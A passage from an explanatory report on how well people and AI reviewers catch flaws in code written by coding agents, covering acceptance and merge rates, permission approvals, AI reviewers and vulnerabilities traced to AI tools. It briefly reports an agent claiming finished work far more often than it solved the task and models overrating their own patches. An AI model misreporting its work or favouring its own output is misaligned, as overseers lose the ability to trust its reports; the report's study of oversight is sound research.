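These results give little support to the pessimists' view that reviewers defer to AI because they trust it. The AI label did not lead Singh's participants to accept more wrong revisions, and being told about Copilot did not lead Tang's participants to repair fewer bugs. Tang's result supports the optimists on ordinary bugs, but they have no comparable evidence for security.

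Even if reviewers trust AI no more than they trust a colleague, they could still catch a smaller share of the flaws in its code. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the AI models' answers were much longer than people's, though longer code isn't always more complex. If AI leads developers to submit larger or more complicated changes, the findings of Paul and Singh and their colleagues suggest that reviewers will miss more of the flaws.

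## What acceptance and approval rates show

The code review experiments each involved at most a few hundred people. Records of everyday work cover far more decisions, because coding tools log which suggestions users accept and GitHub shows what happened to every pull request in a public project. But these records mainly show how often people accept an AI's work, and most don't show whether the work was secure.

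### Two developers with the same acceptance rate

In the earlier example, an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 40 of them insecure. Ana and Ben each keep 30, but Ana keeps 12 insecure ones and Ben keeps three.

| Invented figures | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Insecure suggestions kept | 12 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Secure suggestions kept | 18 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 92.5% |
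| Share of secure suggestions rejected | 70% | 55% |
| Insecure share of the code kept | 40% | 10% |

Ana did no better than chance at telling secure code from insecure code. Of the code she kept, 40% is insecure, the same share as in everything the assistant offered. Ben told them apart well, and only 10% of the code he kept is insecure.

Ana rejected 70% of the insecure suggestions, but she also rejected 70% of the secure ones. The difference between the two shares is zero for Ana and 37.5 percentage points for Ben.

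An acceptance rate does put a ceiling on how much insecure code people can have rejected, if we know the supply rate:

highest possible share of insecure code rejected = (1 − acceptance rate) ÷ supply rate

For Ana and Ben this comes to more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. But if 10% of suggestions were insecure and a developer accepted 97% of all suggestions, she could have rejected at most 30% of the insecure ones. Her catch rate could still be higher, because she may have accepted other insecure suggestions and then repaired them, which a log of acceptances alone would not show.

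### Single suggestions

Developers keep roughly a third of the code that completion tools suggest. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, cite a study of GitHub Copilot in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions they saw. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a finding that developers at ZoomInfo, a business-data company, accepted about a third of Copilot's suggestions in their daily work.

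Gemini users in the experiment by Jost and colleagues reported adopting far more, an average of 57% with the free version and 56% with the paid one. This doesn't mean they were less careful, because they had asked for each answer, whereas Copilot's completions appear unrequested while someone is typing and many will be irrelevant. The Gemini figures are also personal estimates, ranging from 0% to 100%, and the average counts someone who sent one prompt as much as someone who sent hundreds.

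Jiang and colleagues studied 66,329 suggestions from a coding tool that a large technology company had built for its own developers. They trained a small program to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. On a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions, the program was right 92% of the time. The most useful inputs were the version of the code editor and how often the developer had accepted suggestions over the previous week.

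If a program can predict whether a developer will accept a suggestion before the developer has seen it, habit may play a large part in the decision. But the tool may also suit some people's work better than others'. Someone writing repetitive code could consistently get good suggestions and have sound reasons to accept most of them.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Developers told the company they rejected suggestions that arrived too slowly or so often that they broke their concentration. A developer who rejects insecure code for either reason hasn't recognised the weakness, and would probably have accepted the same code at a better moment.

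### An agent's requests for permission

A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs a command on someone's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement from Anthropic about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The 97% covers only the requests that users still see, so it excludes anything they approved in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

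People hand over more control to AI agents as they gain experience, but they also interrupt the agents more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of the agent's turns, or continuous stretches of work, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

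Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, since someone who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent to stop it. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the common reasons listed was specifically about security.

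Approving nearly everything can be sensible. Most commands an agent proposes are probably harmless, and a developer who has approved the same test command 50 times has little reason to study it again. It is also reasonable to intervene less when an agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

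The approval rate can't show whether people catch rare dangerous commands. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If users went from approving all the dangerous commands to rejecting all of them, the approval rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points.

To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

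This is the best evidence that people approve requests out of habit. The fall during long sessions is what we would expect if people gradually stop reading, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, so they may have cared less than ordinary users would. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than a subtle weakness in code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

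The announcement doesn't include the testers' refusal rate for harmless requests. If they refused about 3% of them, the share of all requests that ordinary users refuse, they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but not nearly well enough to provide reliable protection.

Permission requests also concern the actions an agent takes rather than the security of the code it writes. A user could refuse every dangerous command and still end up with passwords hashed with MD5, because the agent can write that code without doing anything that looks dangerous.

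### Pull requests about security

Code that an agent writes for a shared project usually arrives as a pull request, which maintainers can merge (add to the program) or close without merging. The merge rate is the share of pull requests no longer open that were merged. Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset that, according to *VeeReview* (2026), contains 932,791 pull requests by agents across 116,211 projects.

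*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a subset of AIDev with more detailed records. The subset has 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Five agents wrote the pull requests between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, using much older models than those available now.

The researchers searched titles and descriptions for words such as "password", "exploit" and "patch" to find changes related to security, and got 2,598 candidates. Two of the researchers checked whether each one was mainly intended to prevent, detect or fix a security problem, and kept 1,293. Every candidate that mentioned "vulnerability" qualified, but most that mentioned "patch" or "token" did not. The search would have missed security changes described in other words.

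For comparison, the researchers identified 634 security changes by people in 198 of the same projects.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Security changes merged | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Other changes merged | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| Median time to close, security changes | 3.9 hours | 7.0 hours |
| Median time to close, other changes | 7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

The agents' figures cover 1,130 closed security changes and 30,154 others. Maintainers merged agents' security changes at a rate 15.8 percentage points lower than agents' other changes, compared with a gap of 4.3 points for people. Agents' security changes also received more comments, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.0 for their other changes. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially strict when an agent changes something related to security.

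Most of these security changes were attempts to make a program safer, and the researchers didn't test whether they succeeded, so the changes are not a sample of insecure code. If an agent stored passwords badly while building an ordinary registration page, its work could easily have been counted among the other changes, half of which closed within seven minutes.

### How much of the gap is about security

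Most of the 15.8-point gap comes from differences between the agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two-thirds of the pull requests, and maintainers merged most of them, but few were about security. Copilot and Devin wrote most of the security pull requests, and maintainers often rejected their work, whether or not it involved security.

| Agent | Pull requests | Share about security | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
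|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% |

If maintainers had merged each agent's security changes at the same rate as its other changes, the overall rate for security changes would have been about 64%. The actual rate was 61.5%, so the choice of agent accounts for roughly 13 points of the 15.8-point gap between security and other changes. Claude Code is the only agent with a large gap of its own, based on just 67 security changes.

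Siddiq and colleagues make a similar point about size, which they measured by the number of words in the description:

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |

Security changes did worse only when they had long descriptions, which three-quarters of them had. In that group they also took longer to close, with a median of 16.5 hours compared with 5.7. This is the best sign in the study that reviewers gave security extra attention. But description length also depends on the agent. Codex's security changes had a median of 42 words, compared with 336 for Copilot's and 421 for Claude Code's, so the two tables partly show the same thing.

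The comparison with people has further problems. The human changes came from 198 projects, while the agents' security changes came from 520. Half of all the agents' pull requests came from 22 of the 2,807 projects, and one project supplied 8,913. Siddiq and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues of 157 projects that used Claude Code, where maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. People had the higher rate there too, but both rates were higher than in this comparison, which shows how much merge rates depend on the projects researchers choose.

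Merged pull requests may also have had less review than readers would expect. Developers start Codex themselves, so the person who merges its pull request may have requested the work and already looked at it. That could explain why Codex pull requests without a security purpose closed after a median of about one minute. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Duma and colleagues, which found that people often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

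### Why maintainers rejected agents' changes

Siddiq and colleagues looked for signs in a pull request's text that maintainers would reject it. Rejected security changes tended to be larger, averaging 2,720 changed lines compared with 1,873 for merged ones, and to have longer titles. Mentioning a sensitive subject such as passwords in the title made little difference. The researchers' most accurate program predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, compared with 62% for guessing that maintainers would merge everything. Much of the decision must have depended on things missing from the text, such as the reviewer's expertise or the project's usual practices.

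Vulnerability fixes had the lowest merge rate of the four types of security change, at 54%, but this may have little to do with security. *VeeReview* cites another study of AIDev in which maintainers rejected 46.4% of the fixes that agents proposed. The figures from Siddiq and colleagues give a similar rate for vulnerability fixes, 46.1%.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined what happened to each of 219 rejected security changes from the same dataset. They identified the security changes using a different list of keywords and an AI model.

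| Reason for closing without merging | Share of 219 |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% |
| Closed after a period of inactivity | 12.3% |
| Introduced bugs or broke something | 10.5% |
| Poor design | 5.9% |
| No meaningful improvement | 5.5% |
| Someone else had already done it | 5.0% |
| Distrust of AI-written code | 1.8% |
| Other or unclear reasons | 20.1% |

None of the study's 14 categories of rejection was for introducing a security weakness, though some weaknesses may be among the bugs or the unexplained cases. More than half of the rejections were unexplained or followed a period of inactivity, so a rejected pull request doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer caught a problem. Open distrust of AI accounted for only about four cases.

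### Whether the rejected code was less secure

If reviewers catch insecure code, the changes they reject should contain more of it than the changes they merge. Rabbi and colleagues provide the figures for this test. They ran the scanner Semgrep on each project with and without the agent's change, and counted the changes that produced new security alerts. Their results for the five agents add up as follows:

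| Scanner result | Merged | Rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one new alert | 51 | 29 | 36% |
| No new alert | 303 | 190 | 39% |

Maintainers rejected many changes, but at about the same rate whether or not the scanner found a new problem, so they apparently weren't distinguishing secure changes from insecure ones.

The similarity isn't conclusive. With only 80 flagged changes, chance could have hidden a tendency for reviewers to reject them about ten percentage points more often. The scanner also raises false alarms and misses many weaknesses. If a reviewer asked for a repair and then merged the corrected code, a scan of the final version would not show that the reviewer had caught the problem. Reviewers may also have noticed the worst cases, since they rejected the change with the most alerts (109).

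Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, made a similar comparison for pull requests that nobody had commented on, which were 70% of the agents' pull requests to popular Python projects in AIDev. Of the 4,762 that had closed, 4,557 came from Codex, and maintainers merged 95.7% of Codex's. Of all 4,762, 98.5% left the number of Semgrep security alerts unchanged. If the scanner was roughly right, maintainers could approve nearly everything without letting in many new flaws, so the high merge rate doesn't show that nobody was reading the pull requests.

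An unchanged number of alerts doesn't rule out a new weakness, because the same change may have removed an old one. Merged and rejected changes had similar effects on the number of alerts, so these results don't show that maintainers were selecting the more secure changes.

### How to tell habit from good judgement

Both explanations can be true. If almost everything is safe, a user may be right to approve almost everything, and may also have stopped reading for that reason. The overall approval rate would be high under either explanation, but users would behave differently under each if the code or the stakes changed.

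Someone using good judgement should check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. The longer review times for large security changes fit this. However, Anthropic's February figures show some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, although complexity isn't the same as risk. These figures cover its programming interface, which other companies use to build agents. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise complex work less closely even when they know it deserves more attention.

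Users who judge code well should also approve less of it when its quality drops. If an agent supplied insecure code twice as often after an update and users kept approving 97% of its work, they would probably not be checking it for security. A company could look for this in its own records if it tested a sample of the code for weaknesses before and after the update.

Comparing accepted and rejected code would be more informative if researchers used the version the reviewer first saw. They could then count a flaw fixed during review as caught, even if the pull request was later merged. They would also need to read or attack the code, not just scan it, and compare changes of similar size from the same agent.

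A more direct test would be to plant known flaws in the code, as Anthropic did with commands, but none of these studies of agents' pull requests did so. The test would also need secure versions of the same changes to count false alarms.

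## What this means for overseeing coding agents

A developer who copies code from a forum or accepts an assistant's suggestion decides whether to use each piece. When she gives a whole task to a coding agent, the agent chooses the hash function, the database command and the library settings, and she may first see those choices in a finished change hundreds of lines long. Unless she reads that change as closely as a reviewer would, her catch rate in the formula for insecure code that reaches users drops to zero, and code review has to catch whatever she would have caught.

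The developer's check that is lost when an agent writes the code was often weak. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, users of the rigged chat tool caught at most 18% of the planted flaws, so at least 82 in every 100 would have reached a reviewer anyway. Without that check all 100 do, an increase of at most about 22%. A rise in the amount of code can easily increase the number of flaws reaching reviewers by more than that.

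### More code for each reviewer

EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), citing GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests on the site in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period, so the total must have more than doubled, from about 108 million to as many as 275 million.

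Many GitHub projects have one developer and no reviewer, so these counts don't measure anyone's workload. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites more direct evidence. In 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor agent, developers added 281% more lines of code in the first month, though the gain faded after two months. Telemetry from more than 10,000 developers showed that review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A team that had twice as many pull requests and took 91% longer to review each one would spend almost four times as many hours on review.

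Human reviewers also go through more rounds of discussion for AI-generated code than for human code. The difference was 11.8% in an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues.

The size of agents' changes is also a problem. The security changes that Siddiq and colleagues studied averaged roughly 2,000 changed lines, though that average comes from older agents and a few enormous changes probably inflate it. Reviewers in the experiments by Braz and colleagues read only 140 to 160 lines, and many still missed the flaws. Reviewers would probably catch fewer flaws in a change ten times as long.

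### Three ways to divide the work

The most cautious policy is full review, where a person reads every change before it is added to the program. People may know things the code doesn't show, such as which records are confidential, and someone takes responsibility for the result. Many projects already require people to take part. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

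Full review works only if people keep reading the changes. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and testers refused less often as sessions went on. Someone who has to approve 40 long changes a day may also stop reading them carefully.

Under risk-based review, people read only the changes that certain rules select, such as those affecting logins, encryption or uploaded files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues for spending reviewers' time where it can change the outcome. It also recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time, with some actions always needing approval. The case for risk-based review is that reviewers with fewer changes can read each one properly and look specifically for security problems. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes containing 50 flaws.

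| Policy (invented figures) | Changes read | Flaws in those changes | Reviewers' catch rate | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, hurried | 1,000 | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Risk-based review, good rules | 200 | 35 | 60% | 21 |
| Risk-based review, poor rules | 200 | 20 | 60% | 12 |

With these catch rates, risk-based review does better only if the selected changes contain more than half of the flaws, which is hard to guarantee. A rule that selects changes to login or encryption code could miss a change to error logging, where Braz and colleagues hid the line that recorded users' passwords. A team can test its rules by also reviewing a random sample of the changes the rules exclude.

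The third policy is machine-led review. Scanners, tests and AI reviewers check every change, while people write the requirements and audit a sample of the results. Machines can run the same checks on the thousandth change as on the first, for a few cents each. People can then concentrate on what an agent can't infer, such as which data the program must withhold. Agents did very badly on this kind of task in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

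The audit is difficult because serious flaws are rare. Jarmak gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 will contain about two of them, so catching or missing one changes the machine's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. To learn much about what the machine misses, auditors need to sample suspicious cases more heavily or plant known flaws.

Any check also has to be able to stop a change. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change.

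### Making the agent's first draft safer

The easiest measure is to put security requirements in the agent's instructions. This lowers the supply rate, so it helps under all three policies. In the test by Wu and colleagues, a single sentence asking for secure code helped three of the four agents substantially but barely helped the fourth.

More specific instructions seem to work better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites experiments in which telling the model to act as a security-minded developer reduced vulnerabilities by up to 56%, and guidance tailored to each weakness reduced them by 94.5%. The second figure comes from a benchmark whose tasks each target a known weakness, so the researchers could tell the model what to avoid. A team assigning ordinary work usually can't be that specific, but it can write down the mistakes its program is most exposed to.

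A separate security pass goes further by having an AI model review code after it is written. Surikov had four Claude models write Python programs for 26 tasks covering nine types of weakness. An AI reviewer examined each program, and the model that wrote it then repaired it using the review and some security guidance. After the repairs, the average number of problems that two scanners reported per program fell 42%, from 1.34 to 0.78. The fall was 57% when the model also received the scanners' findings.

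The second result is partly circular because the same scanners supplied the findings and graded the repairs. No condition gave models the guidance without the review, so the review may account for only part of the improvement. Opus 4.8, which wrote the cleanest first drafts, improved by only 9% without the scanners' findings. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a type of problem that the scanners hadn't found in the first draft, so repaired programs need another check.

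### Scanners, tests and evidence

Static analysis is well suited to catching some of the mistakes agents make. Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep on 675 security-related pull requests by agents and got 853 findings. The most common type was an inefficient regular expression, a text-matching pattern that can take so long on some inputs that the program stops responding. A tired reader could easily miss this, whereas a scanner checks for it every time. But scanners miss weaknesses that depend on what a program is for, so a scan with no findings is weak evidence that a change is secure.

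Ordinary tests have a similar limit. Shen and colleagues looked at 14,446 patches from 39 coding agents. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, but a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of them. Those tests checked whether the code worked, and tests of that kind are even less likely to reveal security flaws. Tests help more with security when they attempt an attack, for example by logging in as one user and requesting another's records.

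Someone has to decide what those tests should check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can compare the code only with itself. If an agent leaves out the rule that users must not see each other's records, its tests will probably leave it out too, and a reviewer given only the code has no written rule to check it against. This is the best reason to keep people in charge of requirements when machines lead the review.

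Keeping changes small should help human reviewers, who missed more flaws in wide-ranging changes in Chromium OS and accepted more wrong revisions when code was complex. However, no experiment described here tested whether reviewers catch more flaws when agents' work is split into smaller pieces. Splitting could also hide flaws that arise from several changes together. For example, if one change lets users upload files and another displays them to visitors, each could look harmless to a reviewer who never saw the other.

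Agents can also attach evidence to a pull request, such as the reason for the change and test results. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were more willing to review an AI-written change if it had a clear purpose and limited scope, had been validated beyond the project's automatic tests, and had a responsive person who would maintain the code later. They didn't reject AI-written changes on principle. These are stated preferences, and the survey doesn't show that such evidence leads reviewers to catch more flaws.

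An agent's report that it has finished a job is poor evidence that it has. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs by four models in which one model submitted work in all of its runs but solved the problem in only 44% of them. Output from a test that the agent didn't write, run on the exact version under review, would be much more useful.

### What AI reviewers approve

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested how well AI reviewers spot plausible but wrong patches. They took 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mostly by using stronger tests. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the project's code and run their own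 tests.

| Share of the 55 wrong patches accepted | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

At every setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer, and Opus rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each effort level. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, for about five cents more per review, but only one more at high than at medium. Sonnet caught three more at medium than at low, and another six at high. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

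A reviewer this unreliable can still be a good filter before human review, but it is a poor replacement for it. Suppose agents submit 1,000 patches and 167 are wrong, about the error rate for Django under the stronger tests. At the rates in the experiment, Opus at medium effort would let about 79 of the wrong patches through and block about 48 correct ones, at a total cost of about $95.

The true results may be better than those in the table. An AI check of the labels flagged 32 of the 55 wrong patches because the problem report may not have required the behavior that the failing test checked. If so, some of the approvals counted as mistakes were reasonable. Without those 32, only 23 wrong patches remain, too few to show clearly that more effort helps.

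The experiment also provides little evidence about security. Reviewers had instructions to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional fault, and to treat security remarks as feedback. Reviewers asked to look for vulnerabilities might do better or worse.

AI security reviewers also need stricter scoring. A reviewer could block an insecure change because of an imaginary problem, and the real vulnerability could remain after the author "fixes" the imaginary one. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore proposes scoring three things separately: whether the reviewer blocks the change, whether it identifies the actual vulnerability, and whether it supports this with evidence. In Shen and colleagues' data, however, most rejections of wrong patches did name the defect that the stronger tests had found.

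### Two checks that each miss 40%

Since every check misses something, teams often use several. How much a second check adds depends on whether it catches what the first one missed:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each of two checks, used alone, would miss 40.

| Overlap between the checks (invented figures) | Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Flaws missed by both |
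|---|---|---|
| Good at different things | 10% | 4 |
| Independent | 40% | 16 |
| Partly the same | 70% | 28 |
| Identical | 100% | 40 |

If two checks each catch 60% of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they miss 16%. If they miss the same flaws, together they miss 40%, and the second check adds only cost and false alarms. The catch rate of each check is therefore not enough to determine how many flaws the two miss together.

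Two checks that are good at different things can catch more than two independent checks. A scanner and a human reviewer, the obvious pair, may not complement each other very well. Chromium OS reviewers did well on dangerous functions, which scanners also find, and badly on access control flaws, which are hard for scanners to detect because access control depends on who should be allowed to do what. An attack test written from the program's requirements is more likely to catch those flaws.

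A human reviewer who sees that an AI reviewer has already approved a change may read it less carefully, the kind of omission that automation bias produces. Showing her the AI's findings only after she has finished her own review would avoid this, but she would lose any time she might have saved by starting from them.

False alarms accumulate too. If each of two checks wrongly blocks 6% of good changes, together they block between 6% and 12%. A team that keeps adding checks may end up with a long list of warnings that developers learn to dismiss.

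### How independent an AI reviewer is of an AI author

The most pessimistic view is that an AI reviewer will miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that this may happen with models from the same family because their training is similar. In the extreme case, the two together would miss as much as either one alone.

Some evidence suggests that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are correlated, especially when the models come from the same developer or are individually accurate. On one set of mostly multiple-choice tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Switching to another company's model may therefore provide less independence as models improve. *Decision Models vs.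 LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge also made largely the same errors, so combining them helped little, although that study was not about code.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

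The improvement could come from using a different model or from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, and a small model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Song also found that when the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with 41% when Claude and GPT-5.4 did one each. Claude and GPT-5.4 therefore missed partly different errors, but together they still missed more than two-fifths of all the errors.

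Repeating a review may add much less when the reviewer only has to accept or reject. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, and none of its verdicts changed. The sample is small, but a team that runs the same reviewer twice shouldn't count that as two checks.

A reviewer that rewrites code can also make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had two models write programs for 116 competition problems and then review their own and each other's work. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final version. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

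| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three that had failed and broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but the results were no better than Claude's own first drafts, so Claude may in effect have solved the problems again. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts considerably when it reviewed them. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the code.

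Self-review can work because a model may be able to detect flaws in code it wrote. When Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to improve the security of earlier programs, it nearly always corrected the outdated encryption setting. The original mistakes may have been more like a human reviewer's oversights than gaps in knowledge. A separate request to look for security problems can fix such oversights, whichever model receives it. Asking the same model again is unlikely to help if it has no information that a library's default setting is dangerous.

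A model may also overrate its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. Reviewing the code in a fresh session, without telling the reviewer who wrote it, should reduce this bias. In Song's experiment, however, reviewing in a fresh session was only slightly better than in the original conversation, and the difference could have been due to chance.

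Part of this apparent favouritism may be a preference for a certain style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time without being told which model wrote which, but two other models judging the same pairs also preferred Claude's, 63% and 64% of the time. Haiku mostly favoured code with written explanations, and its preference for its own work was no longer significant once the researchers removed such differences in style. A reviewer from another company could therefore have much the same bias towards well-presented code.

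### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Some flaws in AI-written code get past every check and reach the public. The best-known count is *Vibe Security Radar*, from SSLab, a security laboratory at Georgia Tech. It covers CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities in particular products) and similar security notices. Between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the laboratory scanned 46,831 notices and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of which it rated critical or high in severity.

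The Vibe Security Radar looks for vulnerabilities introduced by AI tools. It starts from the code change that fixed a vulnerability and uses the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced it. It then searches for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. Finally, an AI model checks whether the earlier change caused the vulnerability.

Several recent entries concern access control, one of the areas where human reviewers did worst in Chromium OS. One program let people without an account gain administrator rights. Another identified trusted users by display name, which anyone could change, when it should have used a fixed account number.

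The count is a minimum because the radar can't detect tools that leave no mark in a project's history, and it covers only published vulnerabilities with a public fix, which was available for 24% of the notices it scanned. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech team gives the example of OpenClaw, a program that appears to be largely AI-written. It had more than 300 security notices, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. The radar can also overcount, since the AI model that makes the final judgement is small and may identify the wrong change as the source of a vulnerability.

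Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but that is not AI's share of all vulnerabilities because, as Zhao points out, failing to detect AI in the other cases doesn't mean that people wrote the code. The comparison between tools is just as unreliable. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the 78 cases, which according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* is partly because they leave the clearest marks.

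Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly numbers rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. The increase doesn't show that AI code was becoming less secure, because agents were also writing much more of it. Published vulnerabilities of all kinds have been increasing for years, and Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates the latest acceleration to October 2022, before AI coding tools were in wide use.

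The radar also doesn't record who reviewed the code. Some of the 78 vulnerabilities may have gotten past a careful reviewer, and others may have gone straight from an agent into a one-person project. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a similar case in hysteria2, an open-source project with about 1,700 stars, where Copilot introduced a command injection risk that a developer later removed with Copilot's help.
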